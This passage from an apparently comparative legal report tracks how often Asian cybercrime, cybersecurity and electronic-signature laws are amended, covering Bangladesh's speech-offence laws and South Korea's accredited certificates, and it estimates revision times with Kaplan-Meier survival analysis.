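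In the Philippines, the courts have changed cybercrime law more than Congress has. The president signed the Cybercrime Prevention Act in September 2012, and the Supreme Court suspended it within a month. In February 2014 the court struck down several provisions, including one that let the justice department block content without a court order and another that let police collect traffic data in real time. It upheld the offence of online libel for the original author of a post, but not for people who react to or share it. Congress had passed no major amendment to the act by the end of 2025, so a list of amendments would leave out the court's changes.

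Pakistan enacted the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act in August 2016. Parliament added offences against children, such as online grooming, in 2023. A much larger amendment in January 2025 created a social media regulator and set a prison term of up to three years for spreading false information likely to cause fear or disorder. It became law six days after the lower house passed it.

In an earlier attempt to amend the law, the president issued an ordinance (a temporary law made without a parliamentary vote) in February 2022 that raised the maximum sentence for online defamation from three years to five. The Islamabad High Court struck it down in April. Parliament never turned the ordinance into an act, so this report does not count it as an amendment.

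### Bangladesh and its changing titles

Bangladesh has replaced its law on online offences more often than any other state covered here. The Information and Communication Technology Act of October 2006 covered both online offences and electronic signatures, and the signature provisions survived the later changes. The offences caused most of the problems, especially section 57. It punished anyone who published electronic material that was false and obscene, harmed the image of the state or a person, hurt religious belief, or threatened law and order. In 2013 parliament raised the maximum sentence from ten years to fourteen, set a minimum of seven, and let police make arrests without a warrant.

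The Digital Security Act replaced section 57 and several neighbouring sections in 2018. The gazette text of the Bangladesh Parliament's *Digital Security Act 2018* (2018) dates the president's approval to 8 October, exactly twelve years after the 2006 act. Parliament divided most of what section 57 had covered into separate offences with shorter maximum sentences. It also created an offence of propaganda against the 1971 liberation war or the country's founding leader.

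Five years later, parliament replaced that act with the Cyber Security Act 2023. The government introduced the bill on 5 September and parliament passed it eight days later, according to International IDEA's *Government passes Cyber Security Act 2023* (2023). Some offences became bailable, so people accused of them no longer depended on a court's discretion for release before trial.

The maximum prison terms show how far the offences on speech changed.

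| Conduct | 2006 act, after the 2013 amendment | 2018 act | 2023 act | 2025 ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaming someone online | 14 years | 3 years | Fine only | Offence removed |
| Hurting religious feelings | 14 years | 5 years | 2 years | Only hatred that incites violence |
| Disturbing law and order | 14 years | 7 years | 5 years | Offence removed |
| Propaganda against the liberation war or founding leader | No separate offence | 10 years | Shorter term than in 2018 | Offence removed |

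The penalties changed as well as the title, and the difference between fourteen years in prison and a fine is enormous for someone facing prosecution. But all three acts criminalized the same kinds of speech, and under the 2023 act police could still search and arrest without a warrant. Amnesty International's *Repackaging Repression* (2024) describes the 2023 act as a repackaging of the old restrictions.

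The Government of Bangladesh's *Cyber Security Law 2023 Draft* (2023) also kept a tribunal from the 2006 act, two laws earlier, to hear appeals. The 2018 act's stated purpose was the identification, prevention, suppression and trial of digital crime, and Bangladesh Parliament (2023) gave much the same purpose for its replacement. Drafters often copy purpose clauses from one law to the next, so this similarity is weaker evidence of continuity than the offences are.

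The real break came in May 2025, when Bangladesh's interim government repealed the 2023 act and replaced it with an ordinance, according to The Daily Observer's *Cyber Security Act repealed, new ordn promulgated* (2025). That government had taken office after protests forced out the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, in August 2024. The Daily Ittefaq's *Govt issues gazette of Cyber Security Ordinance* (2025) reported that the ordinance was gazetted on 21 May and took effect immediately. The ordinance dropped nine sections of the 2023 act, including most of the speech offences, and ended the cases pending under them.

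Under the ordinance, officials now needed a tribunal's approval to remove or block content, and the government had to disclose what it had blocked, according to The Daily Star. The ordinance's additions included an offence of using AI to commit any of the crimes it listed.

The Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, civil society organisations and academics, complained that the 2025 ordinances "largely reproduce the centralized, state-centric governance model" of earlier governments. Its *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh* mostly concerned the control the executive kept over online service providers. This criticism is compatible with a large reduction in speech offences, because the interim government could remove crimes from the statute while keeping its control over the companies.

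An ordinance in Bangladesh lapses unless parliament adopts it within 30 days of first meeting. Facing this deadline, the parliament elected in 2026 passed 91 bills to make the interim government's ordinances permanent, 24 of them on the last day, according to Dhaka Tribune's *91 bills passed in parliament to convert ordinances into laws*. The cybersecurity bill was among those 24. DigiBanglaTech's *Cyber Security Statute Strengthened* (2026) reported that it passed by a unanimous voice vote on 10 April.

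A unanimous vote under such a deadline is weak evidence that legislators supported the contents. The ordinance and the act therefore count as one replacement, dated April 2026. Counting them separately would suggest that Bangladesh had rethought its law twice in eleven months.

Parliament amended the new act on 30 June, but reports differ on what changed. *Cyber Security Amendment Bill, 2026 passed in JS* (2026), from the state news agency BSS, describes a bill that would make platforms remove content by a deadline and let the telecommunications regulator block material and demand user data. *Bangladesh Parliament Introduces Key Cybersecurity and Narcotics Control Bills* (2026), from the news aggregator ThreatCluster, says the bill only repealed a clause on online gambling, because a fuller gambling law was coming.

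The gambling version seems more likely. Parliament passed a separate gambling bill on the same day, and two days later the government formed a committee to finalise another cybersecurity amendment, according to BSS's *Committee formed to review, finalise draft Cyber Protection (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026). "Cyber Protection" and "Cyber Security" are two English names for the same law. The minister may have been describing the larger amendment still being drafted. If so, the June act only adjusted the cybersecurity law to fit the gambling bill. The count below excludes the June act and would rise by one if the state agency's account is right.

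The larger amendment would bring back much of what the interim government removed. The draft would create offences covering rumours and disinformation, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of 4 million taka, according to Front Line Defenders' *Draft Cyber Protection (Amendment) Act 2026 poses serious risk*, a joint statement by four human rights groups. Section 57 originally set the same maximum prison term in 2006. The draft would make some offences non-bailable again and let more authorities ask for content to be blocked.

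Bangladesh's proposed cyber law would also let officials remove content for "humiliation", defined to include injuring someone's dignity with intent to belittle them. Amnesty considers that definition far too subjective for such a law, according to IANS's *Rights body raises alarm over potential misuse of Bangladesh's proposed cyber law* (2026).

The home minister defends the amendment as a way to protect women and young people from cyberbullying and says it will include safeguards for journalists, according to The Bangladesh Today's *Cyber law to protect journalists, curb cyberbullying, restore decency online* (2026). The government put the draft online on 14 September and allowed little more than a week for comments. It was still a draft on 23 November, when Amnesty International USA's *Bangladesh* (2026) criticised it.

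Bangladesh's speech offences from 2006 were carried into new laws with new titles in 2018 and 2023, and lasted almost nineteen years, so the repeal of a law doesn't prove that its provisions haven't locked in. In this case they probably hadn't, since the governments of 2018 and 2023 seem to have wanted the offences. A later government that didn't want them removed most of them by ordinance within ten months of taking office. That reform may be no more secure, since the next government began drafting a return of the offences within months of making the ordinance permanent.

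### Cybersecurity acts

Japan's Basic Act on Cybersecurity, promulgated in November 2014, is mostly about how the government organises itself. It set up a strategic headquarters in the cabinet and asked operators of important systems to try to protect them, with no fines if they didn't. The Diet amended it in April 2016, 1.4 years later, after hackers stole the records of more than a million people from the national pension service. The amendment extended government monitoring and investigations to public corporations such as the pension service.

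In December 2018 the Diet created a council in which agencies and companies share information about threats. In May 2025 it put the prime minister in charge of the headquarters. This change accompanied a separate law on "active cyber defence", which lets the government analyse some communications data to detect attacks. That law affects companies far more than the amendments to the Basic Act do, but the Basic Act's amendment record shows only the reorganisation.

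China passed its Cybersecurity Law in November 2016 and first amended it almost nine years later, in October 2025. The law requires network operators to verify users' identities and protect their systems, and it requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and other important data inside China. The amendment raised the maximum fine for the most serious failures to 10 million yuan and added an article on AI. It also extended the rules on foreign attackers, which had covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, to anyone abroad who endangers China's cybersecurity.

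The regulator had published a first draft of the heavier fines in September 2022, so even a change the government itself proposed took three years. The rules companies had to follow still changed during those nine years. In late 2021 the regulator and other ministries revised the subordinate rules on security reviews to require a review of online platforms holding data on more than a million users before they listed their shares abroad.

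Vietnam's National Assembly passed its Law on Cybersecurity in June 2018 and replaced it in December 2025, after 7.5 years. The new law, in force since July 2026, merges the 2018 law with a 2015 law on the security of information networks. The 2015 law dealt with the technical protection of systems, while the 2018 law was as much about content and national security. If the 2015 law counts as Vietnam's first cybersecurity law, it was replaced after about ten years.

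One of the best-known parts of the 2018 law required some online companies to store Vietnamese users' data in the country. The government did not specify which companies until it issued a decree in August 2022, so those companies had working rules for little more than three years before the assembly replaced the law.

Singapore's Cybersecurity Act of February 2018 most closely fits the usual description of a cybersecurity law. A commissioner designates critical systems in sectors such as energy, banking and healthcare, and their owners must carry out regular audits and report incidents. By the time parliament amended the act in May 2024, many owners had moved their systems to other companies' computers. The amendment made owners responsible for critical systems that a supplier runs for them. It also brought major cloud and data centre companies under the act and let the commissioner regulate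 systems that are at high risk for a limited time, such as those built for a large international event. The amendment corrected a case of drift 6.3 years after the original act.

Taiwan's legislature passed the Cyber Security Management Act in May 2018. The act covers government agencies and some other organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure. The legislature amended it 7.3 years later, in August 2025. The amendments transferred responsibility for the act to the digital ministry, which had not existed in 2018. They also tightened the limits on agencies' use of products that the government considers a security risk, and strengthened supervision of the non-government organisations the act covers.

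### Twelve laws compared

The count runs to early December 2026 for Bangladesh and Malaysia and to the end of 2025 for the others. Like the data protection count, it may miss minor revisions.

| Law | Enacted | First substantial revision | Years between | Substantial revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Basic Act on Cybersecurity | November 2014 | April 2016 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Singapore, Computer Misuse Act | May 1993 | June 1998 | 5.1 | 5 |
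| Singapore, Cybersecurity Act | February 2018 | May 2024 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Bangladesh, ICT Act and successors | October 2006 | October 2013 | 7.0 | 4 |
| Pakistan, Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act | August 2016 | 2023 | About 7 | At least 2 |
| Taiwan, Cyber Security Management Act | May 2018 | August 2025 | 7.3 | 1 |
| Vietnam, Law on Cybersecurity | June 2018 | December 2025 (replacement) | 7.5 | 1 |
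| China, Cybersecurity Law | November 2016 | October 2025 | 9.0 | 1 |
| Thailand, Computer Crime Act | June 2007 | January 2017 | 9.6 | 1 |
| Japan, unauthorised access act | August 1999 | March 2012 | 12.6 | At least 1 |
| Malaysia, Computer Crimes Act | June 1997 | July 2026 (replacement) | About 29 | 1 |
| Philippines, Cybercrime Prevention Act | September 2012 | None | At least 13.3 | 0 |

Legislatures have revised eleven of the twelve laws, and they first revised eight of those between five and ten years after enactment. All five cybersecurity acts had a substantial revision within about nine years, while three of the seven computer crime acts went more than twelve years without a substantial revision. If compliance costs alone determined the timing, we would expect the computer crime acts to have been revised sooner than the cybersecurity acts.

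The comparison is rough. The cybersecurity acts are all fairly recent, so they may reflect a period in which legislatures amended all kinds of technology laws more often. The list of five also omits Thailand's 2019 cybersecurity act, which had not been substantially amended by the end of 2025. This omission makes it look as if countries amend their cybersecurity acts somewhat sooner than they do.

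The direction of change is much clearer than the speed. Most of the revisions in the table created offences, raised penalties, or gave officials new powers over companies and content. Only two mainly loosened the law, both in Bangladesh, which shortened sentences in 2023 and began removing speech offences in 2025. Thailand's exclusion of defamation did limit its law, but the same amendment otherwise widened control over content. In the Philippines and Pakistan, the cuts to the state's powers came from judges.

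This matters for people who hope to fix a bad first law later. Amendments to data protection laws often gave individuals new rights, but amendments to computer crime laws usually expanded police powers and came mostly from people who wanted the state to be able to do more.

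## How often have e-commerce and electronic signature laws been amended?

The first e-commerce laws mostly gave permission and imposed few duties. In the 1990s many rules required a written and signed contract, and it was unclear whether an email or a click on a website counted. The new laws gave electronic records and signatures the same legal force as paper ones. Companies could keep using paper, so the laws created few of the compliance costs that might protect a law from change. The laws also gave few people a reason to ask for change.

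### The UN model laws

Most Asian drafters worked from the same texts. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on electronic commerce in 1996 and another on electronic signatures in 2001. A model law is a draft that any parliament may copy, alter or ignore. According to UNCITRAL, 88 states have legislation based on or influenced by the 1996 text, including every state discussed below except Indonesia. UNCITRAL lists only 40 states with legislation based on or influenced by the 2001 text, including Thailand, China and Vietnam.

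Both texts apply a principle called functional equivalence, which accepts any electronic method that serves the same purpose as the paper requirement it replaces. A handwritten signature identifies the signer and shows that the signer approves the text. Under the 1996 model law, an electronic method counts as a signature if it does both and is "as reliable as was appropriate" for the purpose. A ticked box may be enough to order a book, but buying a ship would call for a more reliable method.

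The 1996 rule is technology-neutral because it names no technology. UNCITRAL defines technology neutrality as neither requiring nor favouring any specific technology or method, so that the law can adapt as technology changes.

### Whether to name a technology

In the late 1990s many governments thought the digital signature was the best kind of electronic signature. The signer keeps a secret number called a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the document to produce a code. Anyone with the public key can check that the code came from that private key and that nobody has changed the document since. The check does not show who owns the key, so a certification authority verifies the owner's identity and issues a certificate. This system is called a public key infrastructure.

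UNCITRAL's *Possible future work on electronic commerce* (2007) describes three ways legislatures dealt with electronic signatures. Some did not favour any particular technology. Others, including those of India and Malaysia, recognised only digital signatures backed by certificates. Singapore accepted any kind of electronic signature but gave secure ones extra legal weight. Its courts presumed that a secure signature belonged to the person it named unless someone proved otherwise.

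The advantage of naming a technology in a law is that traders know in advance what a court will accept. A technology-neutral law usually leaves that question to a judge. UNCITRAL lists thirteen factors the judge might weigh, including the sophistication of the parties' equipment and whether they had insurance against unauthorised messages.

But a legislature that names a technology may fix the requirements before the technology matures and keep better products out of the market. It may also force people to pay for more security than a small purchase needs. The US state of Utah passed one of the earliest laws of this kind in 1995 and repealed it in 2006. UNCITRAL conceded in 2007 that public key systems had matured, so some of these objections were weaker.

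This was an early technical bet of the kind the Collingridge dilemma warns about, and South Korea's lasted for two decades.

### South Korea's accredited certificates

South Korea enacted its Digital Signature Act in February 1999. Where another law required a signature, an electronic one counted only if the signer used a certificate from a government-accredited authority. Even a secure electronic signature did not qualify without one, as the law professor Keechang Kim explains in an article for Standards University.

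The government had a sensible reason for building its own system. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so browsers distributed elsewhere were limited to 40-bit keys, and later 56-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1998 a Korean government agency developed a cipher called SEED, with 128-bit keys (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011, *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea*). The United States relaxed its restrictions in January 2000, so the main reason for a separate Korean system had largely disappeared within a year of the act.

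By then banks had begun to use the certificates, and twenty offered online banking with them by the end of 2000. A customer downloaded the bank's software, passed an online identity check, and stored the certificate on a hard disk or USB stick. To make a transfer, the customer logged in with a password, typed a one-time code or digits from a printed card, and signed the transaction with the private key.

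Web browsers did not support SEED, so banks had to supply add-on programs. The banks and their suppliers built the add-ons with ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that worked only in Internet Explorer, the dominant browser. Customers with any other browser could not bank online. Banks also made customers install anti-virus software, a firewall, and a program that encrypted their keystrokes.

*Lessons from the Dispute over Korea's Digital Certification Regulation* (Song, 2015) reports that the government made certificates compulsory for these transactions in 2002 and put the requirement into legislation in 2007. Online shops also had to ask for certificates on purchases above 300,000 won (about 250 US dollars in 2010). By 2016 the accredited authorities had issued more than 35 million user certificates in a country of about 51 million people.

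The certificates were not especially secure. In a 2008 government survey of 849 users, 98 per cent kept the private key on a hard disk or removable memory, where a password was its main protection. In one case, two thieves stole 450 million won from 86 accounts using software that recorded victims' passwords.

Many users disliked the system as well. Kim and colleagues surveyed 80 people who had used both Korean and foreign online banking, and 56 of them preferred the foreign services. The respondents were volunteers, so the proportion may differ among bank customers generally. Of the 24 who preferred Korean banking, 14 said they did so mainly because it felt more secure, which may help explain why the system kept some public support.

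### Why the complaints took so long to succeed

Parliament amended the act early on, in a revision promulgated on 31 December 2001. According to Song, the revision adopted the principle of technological neutrality. It broadened the definition of an electronic signature and recognised other kinds of signature if the parties had agreed to use them. But people still needed an accredited certificate where a statute required a signature. In the year the revision took effect, the government also made certificates compulsory in banking, so bank customers could no longer choose an alternative.

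The split between signature law and financial regulation made reform harder. If parliament had changed only the signature act, banks would still have had to follow the financial rules, and the financial regulator could not have given other signatures equal legal status by changing its own rules alone. Song blames part of the problem on fragmentation among ministries.

In 2010 the government said it would allow other methods for online banking and larger purchases if they were as secure as certificates. Kim (2010) reported in *Non-MS tools to be used for e-banking* that critics feared officials would just draw up a short list of approved products. The change seems to have had little effect, because four years later shoppers still needed a certificate for card payments above 300,000 won.

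The president took up the issue at a meeting on regulatory reform on 20 March 2014. Two weeks later the Financial Services Commission, the financial regulator, announced that it would lift the requirement for card payments, according to its *Mandatory Use of Accredited Certificate To Be Lifted for Online Payments* (2014). It kept the requirement for online transfers above the same amount. A revision of the law on electronic financial transactions then ended the commission's authority to choose the authentication method.

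The five or six accredited authorities had a protected market to defend. Keechang Kim argues that the banks benefited too, because courts let them blame customers for negligence when a thief obtained a certificate. In his account, judges deferred to a technology that the statute described as reliable. Kim led a campaign for open web standards and was not a neutral observer. But Song, writing for the state-funded Korea Development Institute, was also critical, and reported that 19,388 certificates had leaked in the first nine months of 2014.

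### What the 2020 overhaul ended

In 2018 the government prepared a bill to abolish the system of authorised certificates, or *gongin injeungseo*, and in 2020 parliament passed a full revision of the act. The revision took effect on 10 December 2020 (Bu, *Goodbye Gongin Injeungseo*). The old text had separate chapters on licensed certification authorities and authorised certificates (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2017), but the new one has neither (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2021). Providers can seek recognition that they meet operating standards, but their signatures no longer need a government-accredited certificate to have full legal effect. The old certificates stayed in use without their special status.

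The market opened unevenly, and the larger platforms gained most. Websites could now choose which systems to accept, and many people found that the one they used did not work where they needed it, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Deregulation Reveals Power Imbalances* (2021). A Korean journal article on the limits of the reform, *개정 전자서명법의 한계와 법제도 개선방안*, lists remaining barriers, including real-name verification rules and separate certificate requirements in different sectors.

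South Korea comes closest to lock-in of the Asian cases so far. By 2010 the government had accepted that the certificate system was a mistake, according to the Korea Times report on the planned alternatives, yet the certificates kept their legal privilege for another decade. Counting amendments would miss this lock-in, because eleven acts had amended the 1999 law by March 2017. At least two of those amendments followed from changes made elsewhere, namely the Personal Information Protection Act of 2011 and the 2013 reorganisation of ministries.

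The statute was only part of the obstacle, though. The financial regulator could have relaxed its own rules much earlier, without a vote in parliament.

Koreans still cite the certificates as a warning. Asia Economy's *WiBro, Public Certificate, Bada OS* (June 2025) credits them with helping to build online government and banking, but argues that the state should not force anyone to use a Korean-made AI model.

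### Singapore, India and Malaysia

Singapore became the first country to enact the 1996 model law when it passed its Electronic Transactions Act in 1998. Parliament replaced the act in 2010 to follow a UN convention on electronic contracts. The new act largely kept the old legal scheme, according to *Differences Between ETA 1998 and ETA 2010*, a comparison by IMDA, the government's media and technology agency. But parliament moved the rules specific to public key systems from the main text to a schedule at the end, which made it easier to accept other methods, such as biometrics.

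Other changes brought the law up to date with technology. The 1998 rules on when a message arrives suited closed networks between companies, and the 2010 act adapted them to email that passes through several servers. The act also confirmed that a contract made by an automated system can be valid even if no person reviews it.

In 2021 Singapore's parliament extended the act to documents such as bills of lading, which entitle the holder to collect a ship's cargo. These had been hard to put into electronic form because a file, unlike a paper original, can be copied and held by several people at once. The amendment passed on 1 February and took effect on 19 March, according to IMDA's *The Electronic Transactions Act 2010*.

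India's Information Technology Act of 2000 recognised only digital signatures. In December 2008 parliament added a wider category of electronic signatures and let the government approve new techniques. This corrected the act's original reliance on one technology, but most of the amendment dealt with other matters, including cyberterrorism, data security and the liability of online platforms. It also created an offence of sending offensive messages, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2015. In 2023 parliament changed some of the act's penalties through a law that amended 42 statutes. The detailed duties of social media companies are in subordinate rules that the government issued in 2021.

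Malaysia passed a Digital Signature Act in 1997, then added a technology-neutral Electronic Commerce Act in 2006 and kept both in force. Businesses that want certificates can use the first, and everyone else can rely on the second. This layering spared Malaysia a fight like Korea's because nobody had to give up a privilege that the older act had granted.

### Thailand, China, Vietnam and Indonesia

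Thailand's Electronic Transactions Act of December 2001 lets people use any suitably reliable signature. Parliament amended it in February 2008 to recognise electronic company seals and printouts of electronic records. In 2019 it passed two more amendments, one adding rules from the UN convention and the other covering digital identity services.

China passed its Electronic Signature Law in August 2004. A minor amendment in 2015 changed the licensing procedure for certification companies. The first substantial amendment, in April 2019, widened the law's scope by allowing electronic signatures in property sales, which the original law had excluded.

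China's E-Commerce Law of August 2018 requires online sellers to register as businesses and platforms to share responsibility for what merchants sell. The legislature had not amended it by the end of 2025.

Vietnam's Law on E-Transactions of November 2005 excluded land certificates, inheritance documents and marriage documents, among others. The National Assembly replaced the law in June 2023 and dropped those exclusions. None of these three states had to undo a legal monopoly for one signature technology. But the Chinese and Vietnamese exclusions were also cautious early choices, and they lasted almost fifteen years in China and almost eighteen in Vietnam.

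Indonesia's Electronic Information and Transactions Law of April 2008 covers electronic contracts and signatures, computer crime and online speech offences. Parliament amended it in November 2016, adding a right to have irrelevant personal information deleted by court order. A second amendment, in January 2024, added duties on platforms to protect children. Gunadi's *Building trust in the algorithm* mentions a further amendment by a 2026 law on criminal penalties. That law brought many statutes into line with a new criminal code, so this report classes the amendment as consequential rather than substantial. Counting it as substantial would raise Indonesia's total from two to three.

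Indonesia has no AI statute, so lawyers apply the 2008 law's term "electronic agent", meaning a device that acts automatically on electronic information. The definition is broad enough to cover AI, but Gunadi considers it inadequate for systems that act with some autonomy.

### Is the Philippine law locked in?

The Philippine Electronic Commerce Act dates from June 2000, and Congress had not substantially amended it by the end of 2025. The 2012 cybercrime act changed the older act's penalties for hacking to match its own, but this counts as a consequential amendment, not a substantial one.

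The rules around the act have changed a good deal. The Supreme Court issued rules on electronic evidence in 2001, and a presidential order set up a certification scheme for digital signatures in 2009. In 2023 Congress passed a separate law, the Internet Transactions Act, on online sellers and platforms. The government issued that law's implementing rules in 2024, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *The Evolution of Tech Governance in Southeast Asia-6*.

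Lock-in would require people who wanted different signature rules. Korea had many such people, as the failed reforms and the organised campaign show. The Philippines seems to have had no comparable push to change its electronic signature rules. Congress could have rewritten them when it returned to related subjects in 2012 and 2023, but it didn't. The most likely explanation is that a simple, neutral rule kept working.

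However, Congress had not substantially amended its data privacy or cybercrime act either. The e-commerce act may therefore have lasted as much because Congress rarely amends such laws as because the act was well drafted.

### Nine laws compared

The count covers revisions through the end of 2025 but may miss minor ones. Singapore Statutes Online's *Electronic Transactions Act 2010* (2010) and the Korean ministry's texts confirm the revisions in those two countries. UNCITRAL's lists match the table's enactment years for Korea, Thailand, India, Vietnam and the Philippines, and for China's signature law.

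| Law | Enacted | First substantial revision | Years between | Substantial revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Digital Signature Act | February 1999 | December 2001 | 2.9 | At least 2 |
| Thailand, Electronic Transactions Act | December 2001 | February 2008 | 6.2 | 3 |
| India, Information Technology Act | May 2000 | December 2008 | 8.6 | At least 2 |
| Indonesia, Electronic Information and Transactions Law | April 2008 | November 2016 | 8.6 | 2 |
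| Singapore, Electronic Transactions Act | July 1998 | 2010 (replacement) | About 12 | 2 |
| China, Electronic Signature Law | August 2004 | April 2019 | 14.7 | 1 |
| Vietnam, Law on E-Transactions | November 2005 | June 2023 (replacement) | 17.6 | 1 |
| China, E-Commerce Law | August 2018 | None | At least 7.3 | 0 |
| Philippines, Electronic Commerce Act | June 2000 | None | At least 25.5 | 0 |

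South Korea is at the top of the table because its law had the quickest first revision, in 2001, but that revision left the certificates' main privilege in place. If we measure to the 2020 overhaul instead, the wait is 21.3 years, longer than for any other revised law in the table.

The timing gives only modest support to the idea that technology-neutral laws need less change. China, Vietnam and the Philippines went longer without a substantial revision than India did, but Thailand's neutral law was amended sooner, and India's amendment was mostly about other things. The content of the amendments is better evidence. Korea, India and Singapore all had to loosen rules written around one technology, while Thailand and China could keep their basic test for a signature and extend it to new uses. UNCITRAL has kept that approach too, and in June 2026 it was working on a single text combining its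 e-commerce instruments from 1996 onwards (UNCITRAL, 2026).

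## How long does the first major revision take, and is that fast compared with laws elsewhere?

The data protection, cybersecurity and e-commerce tables cover 35 laws from 16 jurisdictions. Legislatures have substantially revised 26 of these laws, and half of those first revisions came within about eight years of enactment. Eight years underestimates the typical time to a first major revision because it leaves out the nine laws that have not yet had one.

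### Why averaging the revised laws misleads

Six of the data protection laws date from 2019 or later. By the end of 2025 only Sri Lanka's parliament had revised its law, after 3.6 years, so the average wait among the revised laws in this group is also 3.6 years. That average excludes Thailand's law, which had gone 6.6 years without a substantial revision, and China's, which had gone 4.4. A law from 2022 can be included only if its legislature revised it quickly.

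Treating the unrevised laws as if they changed on the day counting stopped would understate their waits. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a study ends and some patients are still alive. In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that uses the fact that those patients survived at least until a certain date. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) explains the calculation, which works equally well for laws.

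The Kaplan-Meier estimate, S(t), is the estimated share of laws that remain unrevised t years after enactment. It falls only at those points when some legislature makes a first revision. Suppose that n laws are unrevised and still under observation just before such a point, and that d of them then get their first revision. The share that gets past the point unrevised is 1 − d/n. S(t) multiplies these shares together for every such point up to t:

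S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₖ/nₖ)

A censored law counts towards n until its observation ends. After that it leaves the calculation without counting as a revision.

Five of the data protection laws are enough to show how this works.

| Years since enactment | Event | Unrevised laws just before | Share getting past this point | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | South Korea revises | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
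| 3.6 | Sri Lanka revises | 4 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| 6.6 | Observation of Thailand ends | 3 | No change | 0.60 |
| 8.0 | Singapore revises | 2 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| 12.3 | Japan revises | 1 | 0/1 | 0 |

The median wait is the time when S(t) first falls to one half or lower, which here is 8.0 years. The four revised laws alone would give a median of 5.8 years. Thailand's law has no revision in this example, but it still affects the result. While it is under observation, each revision is a smaller share of the laws being observed. After it leaves, Singapore's revision is one out of two laws instead of one out of three.

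### The estimate for all 35 laws

| Laws | Number | Revised | Fastest and slowest first revision | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 14 | 8 | 2.4 and 16.9 years | 12.3 years |
| Cybersecurity and computer crime | 12 | 11 | 1.4 and about 29 years | 7.3 years |
| E-commerce and signatures | 9 | 7 | 2.9 and 17.6 years | About 12 years |
| All | 35 | 26 | 1.4 and about 29 years | 9.0 years |

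The median time to a first major revision is 9.0 years across the whole set. Legislatures substantially revise an estimated 15 per cent of first laws within five years, 57 per cent within ten and 81 per cent within fifteen. Someone who lost an argument over a first law would have had roughly even odds of seeing the legislature reopen that law within a decade, though not necessarily on the same point.

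The differences between the three kinds of law are much less certain. For data protection laws, S(t) is 0.62 after Singapore's revision at 8.0 years and falls just below one half, to 0.497, after Japan's at 12.3 years. For e-commerce laws, S(t) is 0.52 at 8.6 years, and coding one law differently could lower the median from 12 years to 8.6.

Newer laws seem to get their first major revision sooner. The median wait is about 12 years for the sixteen laws passed before 2010 and 7.5 years for the nineteen passed since. This may partly explain why cybersecurity laws are revised sooner than others, because most of them are recent. It also suggests that the 9.0-year figure, which combines the two periods, is somewhat too long for a law passed today. However, the newer group includes eight of the nine unrevised laws, so its median could still change.

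The estimate also shows that, in the Asian set, the chance of a substantial revision rises as a law gets older. About 15 per cent of laws get one in their first five years. Among those still unrevised at five years, about 49 per cent get one in the next five, and among those still unrevised at ten years, about 57 per cent get one by year fifteen. If compliance costs and interest groups gradually entrenched these laws, the chance should fall with age.

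This is evidence against simple lock-in, and it is a little stronger than it looks, because any mixture of quick and slow legislatures tends to make the chance of revision appear to fall with age. The quick ones revise their laws early, so the laws still unrevised later come mostly from the slow ones. However, only twelve laws were still under observation at ten years, and only four at fifteen. *Online tutorial on survival analysis for biomarker discovery* warns that readers easily over-interpret these curves, whose later steps rest on fewer cases.

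### A stricter definition of "substantial"

The five-part test sets a low bar for a substantial amendment. A stricter test would count only broad revisions, meaning those that replace a law or change the rules or penalties for most of the people or organisations it governs. Seven of the 35 laws would get a different result under the stricter test.

| Law | Wait for first substantial revision | Wait for first broad revision |
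|---|---|---|
| Japan, Basic Act on Cybersecurity | 1.4 years | 10.5 years |
| South Korea, Personal Information Protection Act | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| South Korea, Digital Signature Act | 2.9 years | 21.3 years |
| Thailand, Electronic Transactions Act | 6.2 years | About 17 years |
| Pakistan, Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act | About 7 years | 8.4 years |
| China, Electronic Signature Law | 14.7 years | None in 21.3 years |
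| Hong Kong, Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance | 16.9 years | None in 30.4 years |

The recoding raises the median for all 35 laws from 9.0 to 10.5 years, but some of it is debatable. For example, no amendment to Japan's Basic Act is clearly its first major revision. The 10.5-year median counts the 2025 amendment. Counting the 2018 amendment instead would lower the median to 9.6 years, and counting neither would raise it to 12.

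Counting only broad revisions, rather than all substantial ones, lengthens the typical wait by a year or two and the slow cases by noticeably more. Under this stricter test, 30 per cent of laws go fifteen years without a broad revision, compared with 19 per cent that go that long without a substantial one. Much of the change comes from e-commerce laws, whose median wait rises from about 12 years to about 17. The median rises only from 7.3 to 8.4 years for cybersecurity and computer crime laws, and it stays the same for data protection laws. Several early amendments to signature laws made small changes and left the core provisions as they were for much longer.

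### How far to trust the number

These estimates are uncertain because they rest on only 35 laws. If the laws were a random sample, the 95 per cent interval for the share revised within ten years would be about 39 to 75 per cent, based on Greenwood's formula, the usual measure of uncertainty for this method. The corresponding interval for the median time to first major revision would be about seven to thirteen years.

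The sample is not random. Kazakhstan is the only Central Asian state in it, and Nepal, Cambodia and Laos are missing. Laws in larger or richer states attract more lawyers and more commentary in English, which makes their amendments easier to find. Legislatures in the missing states may well be slower to revise their laws. Thailand's 2019 cybersecurity act is also missing, but adding it as an unrevised law leaves the median at 9.0.

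The laws are not independent either. Singapore and China each supply four of them, and a legislature that is slow to revise one technology law is probably slow with the next. States also copy one another's laws and the UN's model texts, which affects when they make revisions. The law firm Hogan Lovells says Asia-Pacific jurisdictions with older data protection laws are upgrading them with items picked from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), such as the duty to report breaches. When several parliaments respond to the same outside event, their revisions are not fully separate pieces of evidence, so the true uncertainty is wider than Greenwood's formula gives.

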